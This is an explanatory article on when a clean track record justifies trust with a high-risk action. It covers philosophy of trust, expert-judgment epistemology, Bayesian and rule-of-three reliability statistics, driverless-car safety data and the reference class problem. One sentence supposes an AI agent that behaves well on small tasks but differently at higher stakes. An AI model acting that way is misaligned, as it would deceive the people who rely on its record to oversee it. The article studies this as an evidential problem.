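# How track records and reputation shape trust in high-risk decisions

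## Trust, reputation and the argument from a good record

People and institutions often let an actor (a person, firm, machine, procedure or AI system) take a risky new step because it has behaved well before. For example, a treasurer who has handled 1,000 small payments for an association without fault might ask the board for sole authority over a transfer of one million dollars. The transfer is a high-risk action, meaning one whose failure would be irreversible or would do far more harm than allowing it usually does good. Most boards would count the 1,000 payments in her favour, and they should carry some weight, but it is harder to say how much and what they are evidence of.

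### Trust and its neighbours

Trust is the willingness to depend on another for something that matters, without fully checking on them or guarding against failure. A board that requires a second signature on every payment depends on its treasurer only a little, because the second signatory would catch most problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry suggests that, past a certain point, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less trust there is between them. So if the small payments all carried a second signature, the treasurer is really asking the board to start trusting her rather than to extend trust she already has.

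Reliance is broader than trust. In the philosopher Richard Holton's account, to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will, which a person can do despite having doubts. People rely on alarm clocks in this sense. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more, and much of the literature is a dispute about what more is needed.

Trustworthiness is a property of the one who is trusted, while trust is an attitude of the one who trusts. People can therefore trust someone untrustworthy or distrust someone trustworthy. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives examples of both kinds of mistake. Professionals handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than measles. Trustworthiness is also nearly always specific to a purpose.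 In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill describes a schoolteacher whom one might trust to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

Trust can be reasonable and still turn out badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is in fact trustworthy. A careful board can have good evidence for trusting someone who turns out to be untrustworthy, and lose money as a result. Here, "warranted trust" means trust no stronger than the evidence about this actor, this action and these stakes supports, because evidence is all a board has to go on. The book chapter *The Value of Trust* defends a similar rule, that trust should normally follow the evidence.

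A track record is the observed history of an actor, system or process, including its successes and failures and the conditions under which they occurred. The definition includes the conditions because a summary such as "1,000 payments without fault" leaves out how large the payments were, who else looked at them and what would have counted as a fault.

Reputation is what others believe about the actor, based on the actor's record, reports about the actor, or the actor's ties to someone else. It can rest on very little evidence. O'Neill cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures measure attitudes toward whole professions, so they don't help a patient judge a particular doctor. O'Neill advises against treating other people's trust as a substitute for evidence, because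 even large numbers of people may have misplaced their trust.

Trust transfer means carrying trust earned in one setting, or by one bearer, over to another. The treasurer wants a transfer between settings, from small payments to a very large one. If the board gave her deputy the same authority because she had trained him, that would be a transfer between bearers. Transfers between bearers are common and often rest on much less than training. In *Trust in Society*, Cook describes research on "depersonalized trust", which people extend to strangers they have no personal experience of because they belong to the same group.

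### What a record is evidence of

Philosophers disagree about what a trusting person counts on, and so about what a good record would have to show.

Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by its dependence on goodwill. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she defines trust, to a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Mere reliance can rest on other things, such as habit, fear or the profit motive. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they were relying on his routine rather than his goodwill toward them.

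On this account, a spotless payment record is rather weak evidence of what matters most. A treasurer who cares about the association, one with tidy habits and one who fears the auditor would all produce the same ledger. Under a test Baier proposed, a trust relationship is in trouble if it would break down once each party knew what the other was relying on to keep it going. If the board learned that its treasurer had stayed honest only because she believed someone was reading every line of the accounts, it would hardly give her sole authority afterwards, even though her record was the same.

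Baier's later Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, include belief in the other's competence alongside belief in their goodwill, and 1,000 correct payments are decent evidence of competence at making payments. Baier also treats trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits, so a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because they think it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. It seems to follow that a record is better evidence of how someone used the discretion they had than of how they would use more.

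Critics have raised two objections to Baier's account of trust as reliance on goodwill. People seem able to trust strangers without assuming their goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

Unlike Baier, who explained trust by goodwill, Russell Hardin explained it by interest. On his view, which he called encapsulated interest, A trusts B to do X when A believes that B has reason to take A's interests into account. Cook notes that the reason may be affection, but is often simply that B wants the relationship to continue. On this view, the treasurer's record suggests that her position with the association has so far been worth more to her than anything she could have got by abusing it, but it doesn't settle whether the position is worth more to her than a million dollars.

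In Hardin's account, people start with a rough estimate of someone's trustworthiness and correct it as evidence comes in. A track record is an obvious source of evidence, but Hardin argues in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* that repeated dealings are only one source. A board may learn as much from finding out what its treasurer stands to lose. The standard objection to Hardin is that he describes reliability and calls it trustworthiness. For example, an employer may treat the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to fantasise about. He has an interest in keeping the relationship going, and his good treatment may be quite dependable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

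Motives matter even to a board that cares only whether the money arrives. Habit, affection, fear and self-interest may all produce the same conduct over 1,000 small payments and different conduct over a large one, so any forecast that goes beyond the record must include a guess about the motive. This applies even if trust is, as some theorists hold, nothing more than a judgment that the risk of relying on someone is low.

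O'Neill's slogan is "trustworthiness before trust". She thinks the sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest, not to increase trust in general. This requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant matter, and in the lecture on audit she adds motivation to the list. A record can be evidence of each of these, but only in the matter it covers. O'Neill argues that particular trustworthy acts could not, even in principle, demonstrate that a person is trustworthy in general. There is also the practical obstacle that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed.

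O'Neill also points to evidence of trustworthiness that does not depend on the length of a record. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it makes itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without asking questions. A treasurer who offered to post a bond against the loss of the million would be doing something similar.

### How an outsider can check a record

All of this supposes that the board can read the record in the first place. Boards often employ a treasurer because they do not understand the accounts, which makes them novices judging an expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Alvin Goldman, a philosopher of knowledge, lists five kinds of evidence the novice might have. They carry over to the treasurer without much strain:

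- The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other. The board can ask why the transfer needs sole authority and see how she handles objections.
- Agreement from other experts, such as treasurers elsewhere who think the arrangement normal.
- Appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials. An accounting qualification would be one.
- Evidence of interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.
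- Past track records.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence about whether to trust them. But to use it, the novice has to know how often the expert was right, and if they could tell that, it is hard to see why they would need an expert.

The solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time, meaning that a novice has no way of judging it, and later become one that anyone can check. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2001 only a specialist could assess it, but on the day itself people in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If the same person keeps making such claims and bystanders keep finding them correct, the bystanders can infer that this person has some special knowledge or method, without acquiring it themselves. Similarly, someone who doesn't know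 what is wrong with an air-conditioning system can still observe that it runs again after the engineer's visit.

Lucky guessing is a poor explanation for a run of correct answers when each question has many possible answers. A doctor, for example, chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and a rocket engineer chooses among indefinitely many sequences of steps for trying to land a craft on the moon.

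The treasurer's board is in a fairly good position by this standard. Even if its members don't understand double-entry bookkeeping, they can find out whether the suppliers were paid. They would find it harder to judge how difficult the 1,000 payments were, or whether an average clerk would have handled them equally well. Goldman's argument is also about knowledge, so it shows how outsiders can establish that someone is able to get things right but leaves open whether she will want to. He acknowledges that the method often fails because people can't get at the record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

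Goldman allows a novice who can verify a few experts directly to extend that trust to others. If the verified experts train other people, the trainees plausibly have comparable knowledge and methods. The verified experts can also vouch for people they did not train. In both cases, trust transfers from one bearer to another for a reason. That reason can be weak, because some experts teach badly or certify too easily, so Goldman wants information about the training as well as the trainer.

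Goldman has a sharper result about agreement, and it applies directly to reputation. Let H be the claim that the treasurer is honest, and let X and Y be two people who believe it. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the two beliefs together it is

$$\frac{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid H)}{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H)}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ \text{not-}H)}$$

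The left-hand fraction gives the weight of X's opinion alone. If Y repeats whatever X thinks, both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by following X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the treasurer is honest or not. Suppose a former employer is three times as likely to vouch for an honest treasurer as for a dishonest one. Endorsements from ten colleagues who heard that employer's account leave the ratio at three. An endorsement from a second employer, who is equally discerning and has separate experience of the treasurer, raises it to nine.

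O'Neill's warning about other people's trust therefore needs a qualification, because reputation is useful when it rests on several independent examinations of the record. Douven and Kriegeskorte's *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* offers some support from a simulation using a large set of real human probability judgments. The simulated agents gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them. They came to defer to good performers even when each agent learned alone, but did so faster when they shared reputations.

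### The argument and its premises

People rely on records mostly because they cannot check everything. Nobody has the time, intellect and experience to establish on their own even the ordinary facts they live by, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a person's own date of birth as an example. Baier argues that no one can look after everything they value alone either, and that anyone close enough to help can also do harm. Checking also takes time. O'Neill recalls a midwife who complained that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. An association that examined every small payment as carefully as a million-dollar one would get little else done.

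Relying on a person's record usually works. The engineer who fixed the system last year can probably fix it again, and a clerk who has paid the bills correctly for years will very likely pay the next one correctly. Someone who refused to draw such inferences would be worse at predicting ordinary conduct and would treat many reliable people unfairly.

The argument from a good record starts from the observation that an actor has done many things of some kind without a known failure, and ends with the conclusion that the actor may now be trusted with a particular high-risk action. Four premises connect the observation to the conclusion.

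1. **The record is long enough for the risk at issue.** A run without failures puts a limit on how frequent failures can plausibly be, and a longer run gives a tighter limit. How tight it needs to be depends on what a failure would cost.
2. **The new action resembles the recorded ones.** The resemblance has to lie in whatever makes such actions succeed or fail. Two payments can use the same form and the same bank and differ in everything that might go wrong.
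3. **The record is complete.** It includes the faults that occurred, and also the occasions when a fault nearly occurred and luck prevented it.
4. **The actor's reasons for behaving well still hold at the new stakes.** Whatever kept the treasurer honest over small sums, be it loyalty, habit, fear or the wish to keep her job, is still there and still strong enough when the sum is a million dollars.

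People seldom state the premises of the argument from a good record. They say that someone has never done anything wrong and leave the rest unstated. Past compliance can then end up replacing any examination of the new act, which is informally called trust laundering.

The second and fourth premises are easy to confuse because a larger sum affects both. The second is about the task. A million-dollar transfer might go to a foreign bank under rules the treasurer has never used, and she could fail at it despite good intentions. The fourth is about her motives, and it could be false even if the transfer differed from the earlier payments only in amount. A pump has no motives, so the argument for trusting a pump needs only the other three premises.

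## How much a run without failures proves

Whether a record is long enough depends on what the board stands to gain and lose. Suppose that an outside accountant would charge 1,000 dollars to verify the treasurer's transfer and would catch any failure, and that a failure nobody caught would cost the association 1,000,000 dollars. Let $p$ be the probability that she fails. Skipping the check saves 1,000 dollars for certain and loses $p \times 1{,}000{,}000$ dollars on average, so it pays only if

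$$p < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

The trust threshold is the highest failure probability at which skipping the check is still worthwhile. It falls as the amount at risk rises. If a check costs 20 dollars and the payment at risk is 1,000 dollars, the threshold is 2%, so a board could sensibly let the treasurer pay ordinary bills unchecked and still verify the big transfer. The threshold also depends on how good the check is. If the accountant would catch only half of all failures, the check is worth half as much, and the threshold for the big transfer doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

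Assume for now that the transfer is one more payment like the others, so that 1,000 clean payments bear on it directly.

### Two estimates from the same record

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely the next trial is to succeed after an unbroken run of successes. His rule of succession starts from ignorance, in the sense that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A treasurer with failure probability $p$ gets through $n$ payments without a fault with probability $(1-p)^n$. Weighting each value of $p$ by that probability, as Bayes' theorem requires, gives the density $(n+1)(1-p)^n$, and the average value of $p$ is then

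$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The next payment therefore succeeds with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 1,000 clean payments, the probability of failure is 1/1,002, or 0.0998%, just under the threshold. Skipping the check has an expected cost of 998 dollars and saves 1,000, so the board gains two dollars on average.

Such a thin margin depends heavily on the starting assumption. Laplace's formula with $n = 0$ gives a failure probability of one half, so the board would expect a new treasurer to get half of all payments wrong. Another common way to represent ignorance, from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on values of $p$ near 0 and 1. It gives 0.05% on the same record.

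The rule of three avoids starting assumptions by asking how bad the treasurer could be and still have a reasonable chance of producing this record. Set the chance of a clean run at 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Anyone with a failure rate above $3/n$ would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of making $n$ payments without a failure, so statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 1,000 payments the bound is 0.3%, three times the threshold. The treasurer would need about 3,000 payments without a failure to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

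The same record therefore passes on one calculation and fails on the other. The results are consistent because, under Laplace's assumption, her average failure rate is near the 0.1% threshold, but the probability that her true rate is below it is only about 63%.

A board should use the average if it believes its starting assumption and only wants to do well on average over many such decisions. The upper bound is the better guide for a board that can't defend its starting assumption or couldn't survive losing the million. Most small associations would be in that position, as would most people making an irreversible decision.

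### What the numbers assume

Engineers face the treasurer problem with software that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard example. If a system handles 4,602 test demands without failure, its owner can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. The calculation follows the rule of three, but uses 4.6 instead of 3 because the confidence level is 99% rather than 95%.

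The claim holds only if the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. Testers also have to draw each case with the same probability as it has in real use. They need a perfect "oracle", their word for whatever decides if a trial succeeded, because a failure that nobody notices is recorded as a success. Finally, the failure rate has to stay constant throughout, which is a poor assumption for a treasurer, who may learn or get bored.

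Bishop and colleagues also describe a case in which the evidence fell short of the requirement. In the early 1990s, the designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, wanted its protection software to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence justified this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software had a simpler hardware backup, for which a stronger reliability claim could be justified. Regulators accepted the weaker figure based on the production process and extensive analysis of the code. Statistical testing supported it only after they had licensed the reactor.

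Adding a safeguard is a reasonable way to deal with a short record, and the treasurer could do the same. If she posted a bond covering 900,000 dollars of any loss, the association would stand to lose 100,000 and the threshold would rise to 1%. Her upper bound of 0.3% is well below that, and about 300 clean payments would have been enough to meet it.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

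Some requirements are so strict that no feasible record could show that a system meets them. The best-known comes from civil aviation, which requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing it would take to justify a claim like this. They considered a program that fails at random at some constant, unknown rate, and an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate. If the program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

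$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for any length of time without failing has even odds of running that long again without failing. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years.

Laplace's assumption leads to almost the same result for separate trials, where the chance that the next $m$ trials all succeed after $n$ straight successes is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 1,000 clean payments, the chance that the treasurer's next 111 will all be clean is about 90%, and the chance for her next 1,000 is about 50%. A board that gives her permanent sole authority therefore takes a much larger risk than one that waives the check once, even if every payment is the same size.

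An observer can escape this by starting with a strong opinion, but then the conclusion rests mostly on that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but is willing to test for only 1,000. That observer more or less has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

One possible basis for a strong opinion about a system is the record of the people who built it. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule of succession to that record. If a firm's last eight products all met the standard, the probability that the ninth will meet it is 9/10. This is useful to know but far too weak to support a claim that the chance of failure is measured in billionths. It is also optimistic, since it assumes that the ninth project is similar to the other eight and that those eight did meet the standard. For most development methods, there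 is little quantitative evidence that products met the standard. Combining a good process with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but the gain is modest compared with how much more confidence the claim needs.

Most real records include failures that have since been fixed, and repairs improve reliability less than one might hope. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause trouble tend to show up early and get fixed, leaving faults that rarely cause it and are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor needs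 to see a new run without failures to judge whether the repair worked.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated test times for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would take 114 years, and budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten copies. Even these times are too short, because a single observed failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

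Testers could try to save time by extrapolating from how the failure probability falls as they fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed bugs. If that trend had continued, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd alone would have taken around 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that seldom receive an input but can process one quickly. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Flight controls receive about ten inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them.

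Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation has made very long tests feasible. They think the doubt is now about whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. They also object to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which nobody can prove reliability. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence its owners can collect.

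### What the board already believes

The conclusion drawn from a run without failures depends heavily on prior beliefs, but very few people could justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, requires only the few beliefs an assessor can justify. It then finds the worst result among all the sets of starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

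Suppose the treasurer's references and an audit have made the board 90% sure that she fails on no more than 1 payment in 10,000, but the board has no view on how often she fails if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that she fails on every payment. Her average failure probability is then about 10%, a thousand times the threshold, despite the excellent references.

The 1,000 clean payments, still assumed to be independent, rule out a treasurer who always fails. The worst case is now that, if the board's doubt is justified, the treasurer fails on roughly 1 in 900 payments. That rate is high enough to do harm but low enough that 1,000 payments could go through without a failure by luck. The worst-case average failure rate is then about 0.014%, a seventh of the threshold. In this example the references and the record are far more convincing together than either is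 alone, because the references make a low failure rate credible and the record rules out very high ones.

The same method helps a board much less when its beliefs are weaker. Salako and Muhammad (2025) used it in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* to see how much the 4,602 figure depends on Laplace's starting assumption. Under that assumption, 4,602 clean demands justify a 99% probability that the software will handle the next 46. They then kept only the total probability that the assumption gives to each of three ranges of failure rate, and used the least favourable distribution within each range. The number of clean demands needed rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they set the boundaries between the ranges. It rose as high as 52,000 for two claims about longer periods of future operation, which also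 need 4,602 clean demands under Laplace's assumption.

That is roughly a tenfold increase from a change many people would regard as a technicality. The increase is so large because Laplace's assumption assigns almost no probability to very low failure rates. It gives only 1 chance in 10,000 that the software fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, whereas the treasurer's board thought the equivalent claim 90% likely.

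Under either approach, a failure greatly increases the number of demands needed to support the same claim. With one failure in the record, supporting the claim about the next 46 demands takes 9,229 demands in total under Laplace's assumption, and between about 52,000 and 63,000 under the conservative method. Salako and Muhammad found that, for some starting beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

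#### The chance that nothing is wrong

Some systems are simple enough that they may contain no faults at all, and a faultless system will not fail however many demands it receives. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that a short program is faultless and, if it isn't, considers all failure rates equally likely. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the probability that the program is faultless rises to 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. The program therefore has at least a 99.9% chance of surviving any number of further demands. If the engineer had ruled out a faultless program from the start, the chance of surviving just another 1,000 would be about even.

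In the conservative version, if the engineer's doubts might concern a failure rate too small for 1,000 demands to distinguish from zero, the guaranteed probability of faultlessness stays at 50% however long the test goes on. Raising it takes some other kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice provides such evidence. They say that proving the absence of bugs supports the claim that a program has none, but gives an assessor little information about how often a program with bugs would fail.

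The idea applies only partly to people. A treasurer might be incapable of stealing, but hardly of typing the wrong account number.

### When more successes lower confidence

Suppose all 1,000 of the treasurer's payments came from one standing order, which she set up correctly on her first day. If the first payment was right, the rest were bound to be right too, so the board has seen her set up a standing order correctly only once. From that one success, the rule of succession gives a probability of one third that she will get the next standing order wrong.

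Assessors often cannot rule out that failures come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this doubt with two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure follows another. Failures cluster when the second is higher than the first. In the paper's basic example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000, wants to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000, and has some suspicion that results cluster. As tests without failures accumulate, the lowest confidence in the 1 in 10,000 target consistent with these beliefs rises for a while, then falls and never recovers.

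A long enough run without failures can be evidence that a system is bad rather than good. A good system with independent results and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row, and about a 0.005% chance of passing a million. A bad system might have a failure rate just above the target of 1 in 10,000 and perfectly correlated results, so that it either passes every test or fails every test. It would have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests in a row.

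Salako and Zhao point to ordinary ways that something like perfect correlation could happen. All the test cases might be easy, for instance, or a broken oracle might be failing to report errors.

If there is a chance that the system is faultless, confidence levels off instead of declining, because a faultless system would also pass every test. With a 70% prior probability of faultlessness and a 10% suspicion of clustering, Salako and Zhao's formula gives a ceiling of about 87.5%. More tests of the same sort cannot raise it, since the system would pass them under either remaining explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, the assessor needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the oracle.

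A few failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident in a system than a spotless run would. If the system's results were perfectly correlated, they would be all successes or all failures, so the first failure after a success rules out perfect correlation, the most worrying explanation for the successes. The assessor still needs a great deal of extra testing to reach that greater confidence.

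These results describe the worst case among the beliefs an assessor has not ruled out. An assessor with good reason to think the trials are independent can keep gaining confidence from clean results. It would help the treasurer's board to find out whether her payments went to different suppliers and required new decisions, which could matter more than whether she made 1,000 payments or 2,000.

### Driverless cars

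Makers of driverless cars are publicly trying to build a record long enough to judge the risk of deaths. In 2016, American drivers had about one fatality for every 100 million miles. According to *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American research institute RAND, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, with 3 divided by the exact national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would have needed more than 12 years to cover that distance.

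At the time, no developer of self-driving cars had logged nearly enough test miles to show that its cars were safe. The most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million autonomous miles, RAND statistician Susan Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

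The 275 million miles would also prove only that the cars were no worse than people. Proving that they were better would take far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement, but criticises that estimate and others for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are very few crashes.

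Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so at that pace the fleet would have passed RAND's 275 million early in July.

Reaching that distance isn't enough to pass RAND's test, which also required that nobody die. Waymo reports fatal crashes only in a combined category with serious injuries, and says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in the cities where it operates.

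The record is much stronger on more common kinds of harm. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper bound on a count of 3 is just under 8, still less than a seventh of the human figure. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury is 82% lower than the human rate.

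In three of the cities, Waymo's cars have had no serious-injury crashes, so the rule of three applies. The bounds and benchmarks below are in crashes per million miles.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | 95% upper bound | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

None of the three records includes a serious crash, but they differ greatly as evidence of safety. In Los Angeles the cars are clearly safer than human drivers by this measure. The Austin record only just passes the same test, and would fail it at 99% confidence. The Atlanta record does not yet show that the cars are even as safe as human drivers, who would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

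Most of these figures come from the company, but independent research supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, during which Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

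IIHS could not do the calculation for any other company because American rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. A competitor could truthfully say that it had reported very few crashes, and nobody outside the company could tell whether its cars were safe or had just driven very little.

Waymo supplements its mileage with other evidence, much as Littlewood and Strigini recommended for software. It simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing the drivers involved with its own system. According to Waymo, the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulator is accurate, such tests can provide evidence about deaths long before the mileage can.

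The company decides whether new software is safe enough to release by preparing a safety case, a structured argument with test evidence, rather than by using the crash record. A new version has no miles of its own when it goes into service. The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software, because splitting them up would leave too few miles per version to show much.

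## Whether the new action resembles the old ones

The treasurer's 1,000 clean payments are direct evidence about the million-dollar transfer only if the transfer resembles them. It does in some ways, since she will use the same bank and fill in the same form. But the sum is far larger than any she has handled, the money is going abroad, and she wants to send it without a second signature.

### Which record counts

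Every event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a second signatory saw all 1,000 payments, 40 of them were for more than 10,000 dollars, and three went to foreign banks. The board can then put the transfer in at least four classes. The estimates below come from Laplace's rule of succession and the exact version of the rule of three.

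| Class | Clean payments on record | Estimated chance of failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Payments over 10,000 dollars | 40 | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| Payments to foreign banks | 3 | 20% | 63% |
| Payments nobody else could see | 0 | 50% | none |

The board's threshold for skipping the accountant's check was 0.1%, so its decision depends on which row it uses. A broad class has plenty of cases, but many may have little to do with the transfer. Narrower classes are more relevant but have fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the transfer itself. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't settle which class to use when two overlap and neither contains the other, as with large payments and foreign ones.

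A board that treats probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies still faces this problem, because it has to decide which facts ought to shape the belief. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of all the main interpretations of probability face it. He thinks the versions that avoid it constrain probabilities so little that it becomes unclear why anyone should act on them. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes a similar point about medicine and other fields that need a probability for one person.

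A bank with records of ten million transfers, for example, can find out whether size, destination or oversight predicts failure, and group its cases accordingly. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* defends such statistical methods for anyone making many predictions at once, but concedes that they cannot solve the reference class problem for an individual case. They therefore cannot solve it for a board with one treasurer and one transfer to judge.

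The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a deeper difficulty in the 1950s. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before it. Every green emerald examined before that date is therefore also grue. The evidence up to then fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds first examined later.

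The treasurer's record has the same feature. Compare two descriptions of her:

- She pays correctly whatever the amount.
- She pays correctly up to 100,000 dollars and steals anything larger.

Each description predicts 1,000 clean small payments with certainty, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1. If the board thought the first description was 19 times as probable as the second before she started work, it should still think so after 1,000 payments, or after 10,000. The payments are evidence against other possibilities, such as a treasurer who makes careless mistakes, so they raise the board's confidence in both descriptions together. The owner of an AI agent that has only handled small tasks is left with the same two hypotheses.

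Goodman answered that people should make predictions using the words they have habitually used in past predictions, and "green" has a much longer history of such use than "grue". This rule is little help with the treasurer, because "honest when the sums are small" is an odd phrase but describes a familiar kind of person.

It is better to ask why the earlier payments went well and whether those causes will still be there. Perhaps the accounting software rejected any payment without a matching invoice, the second signatory caught her typing errors, or suppliers returned overpayments, so that her mistakes never became losses. Resemblance matters in these respects because a change in any of them could change the result, while the colour of the form and the day of the week don't matter even if they were the same on all 1,000 occasions.

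This also suggests how to choose a row in the table. If the board can show that the invoice check prevented errors and that it will apply to the transfer as well, the thousand payments are relevant despite their size. If the second signature prevented them, the record belongs to the treasurer and the signatory together, and the treasurer has no record of acting alone. If nobody knows why the payments went well, the board has reason to keep the new conditions as close to the old ones as it can.

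### How consistently people behave

Character is one possible cause of a person's past success. If the treasurer is honest in general, she will be honest when she handles the transfer too. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether many people have such general traits.

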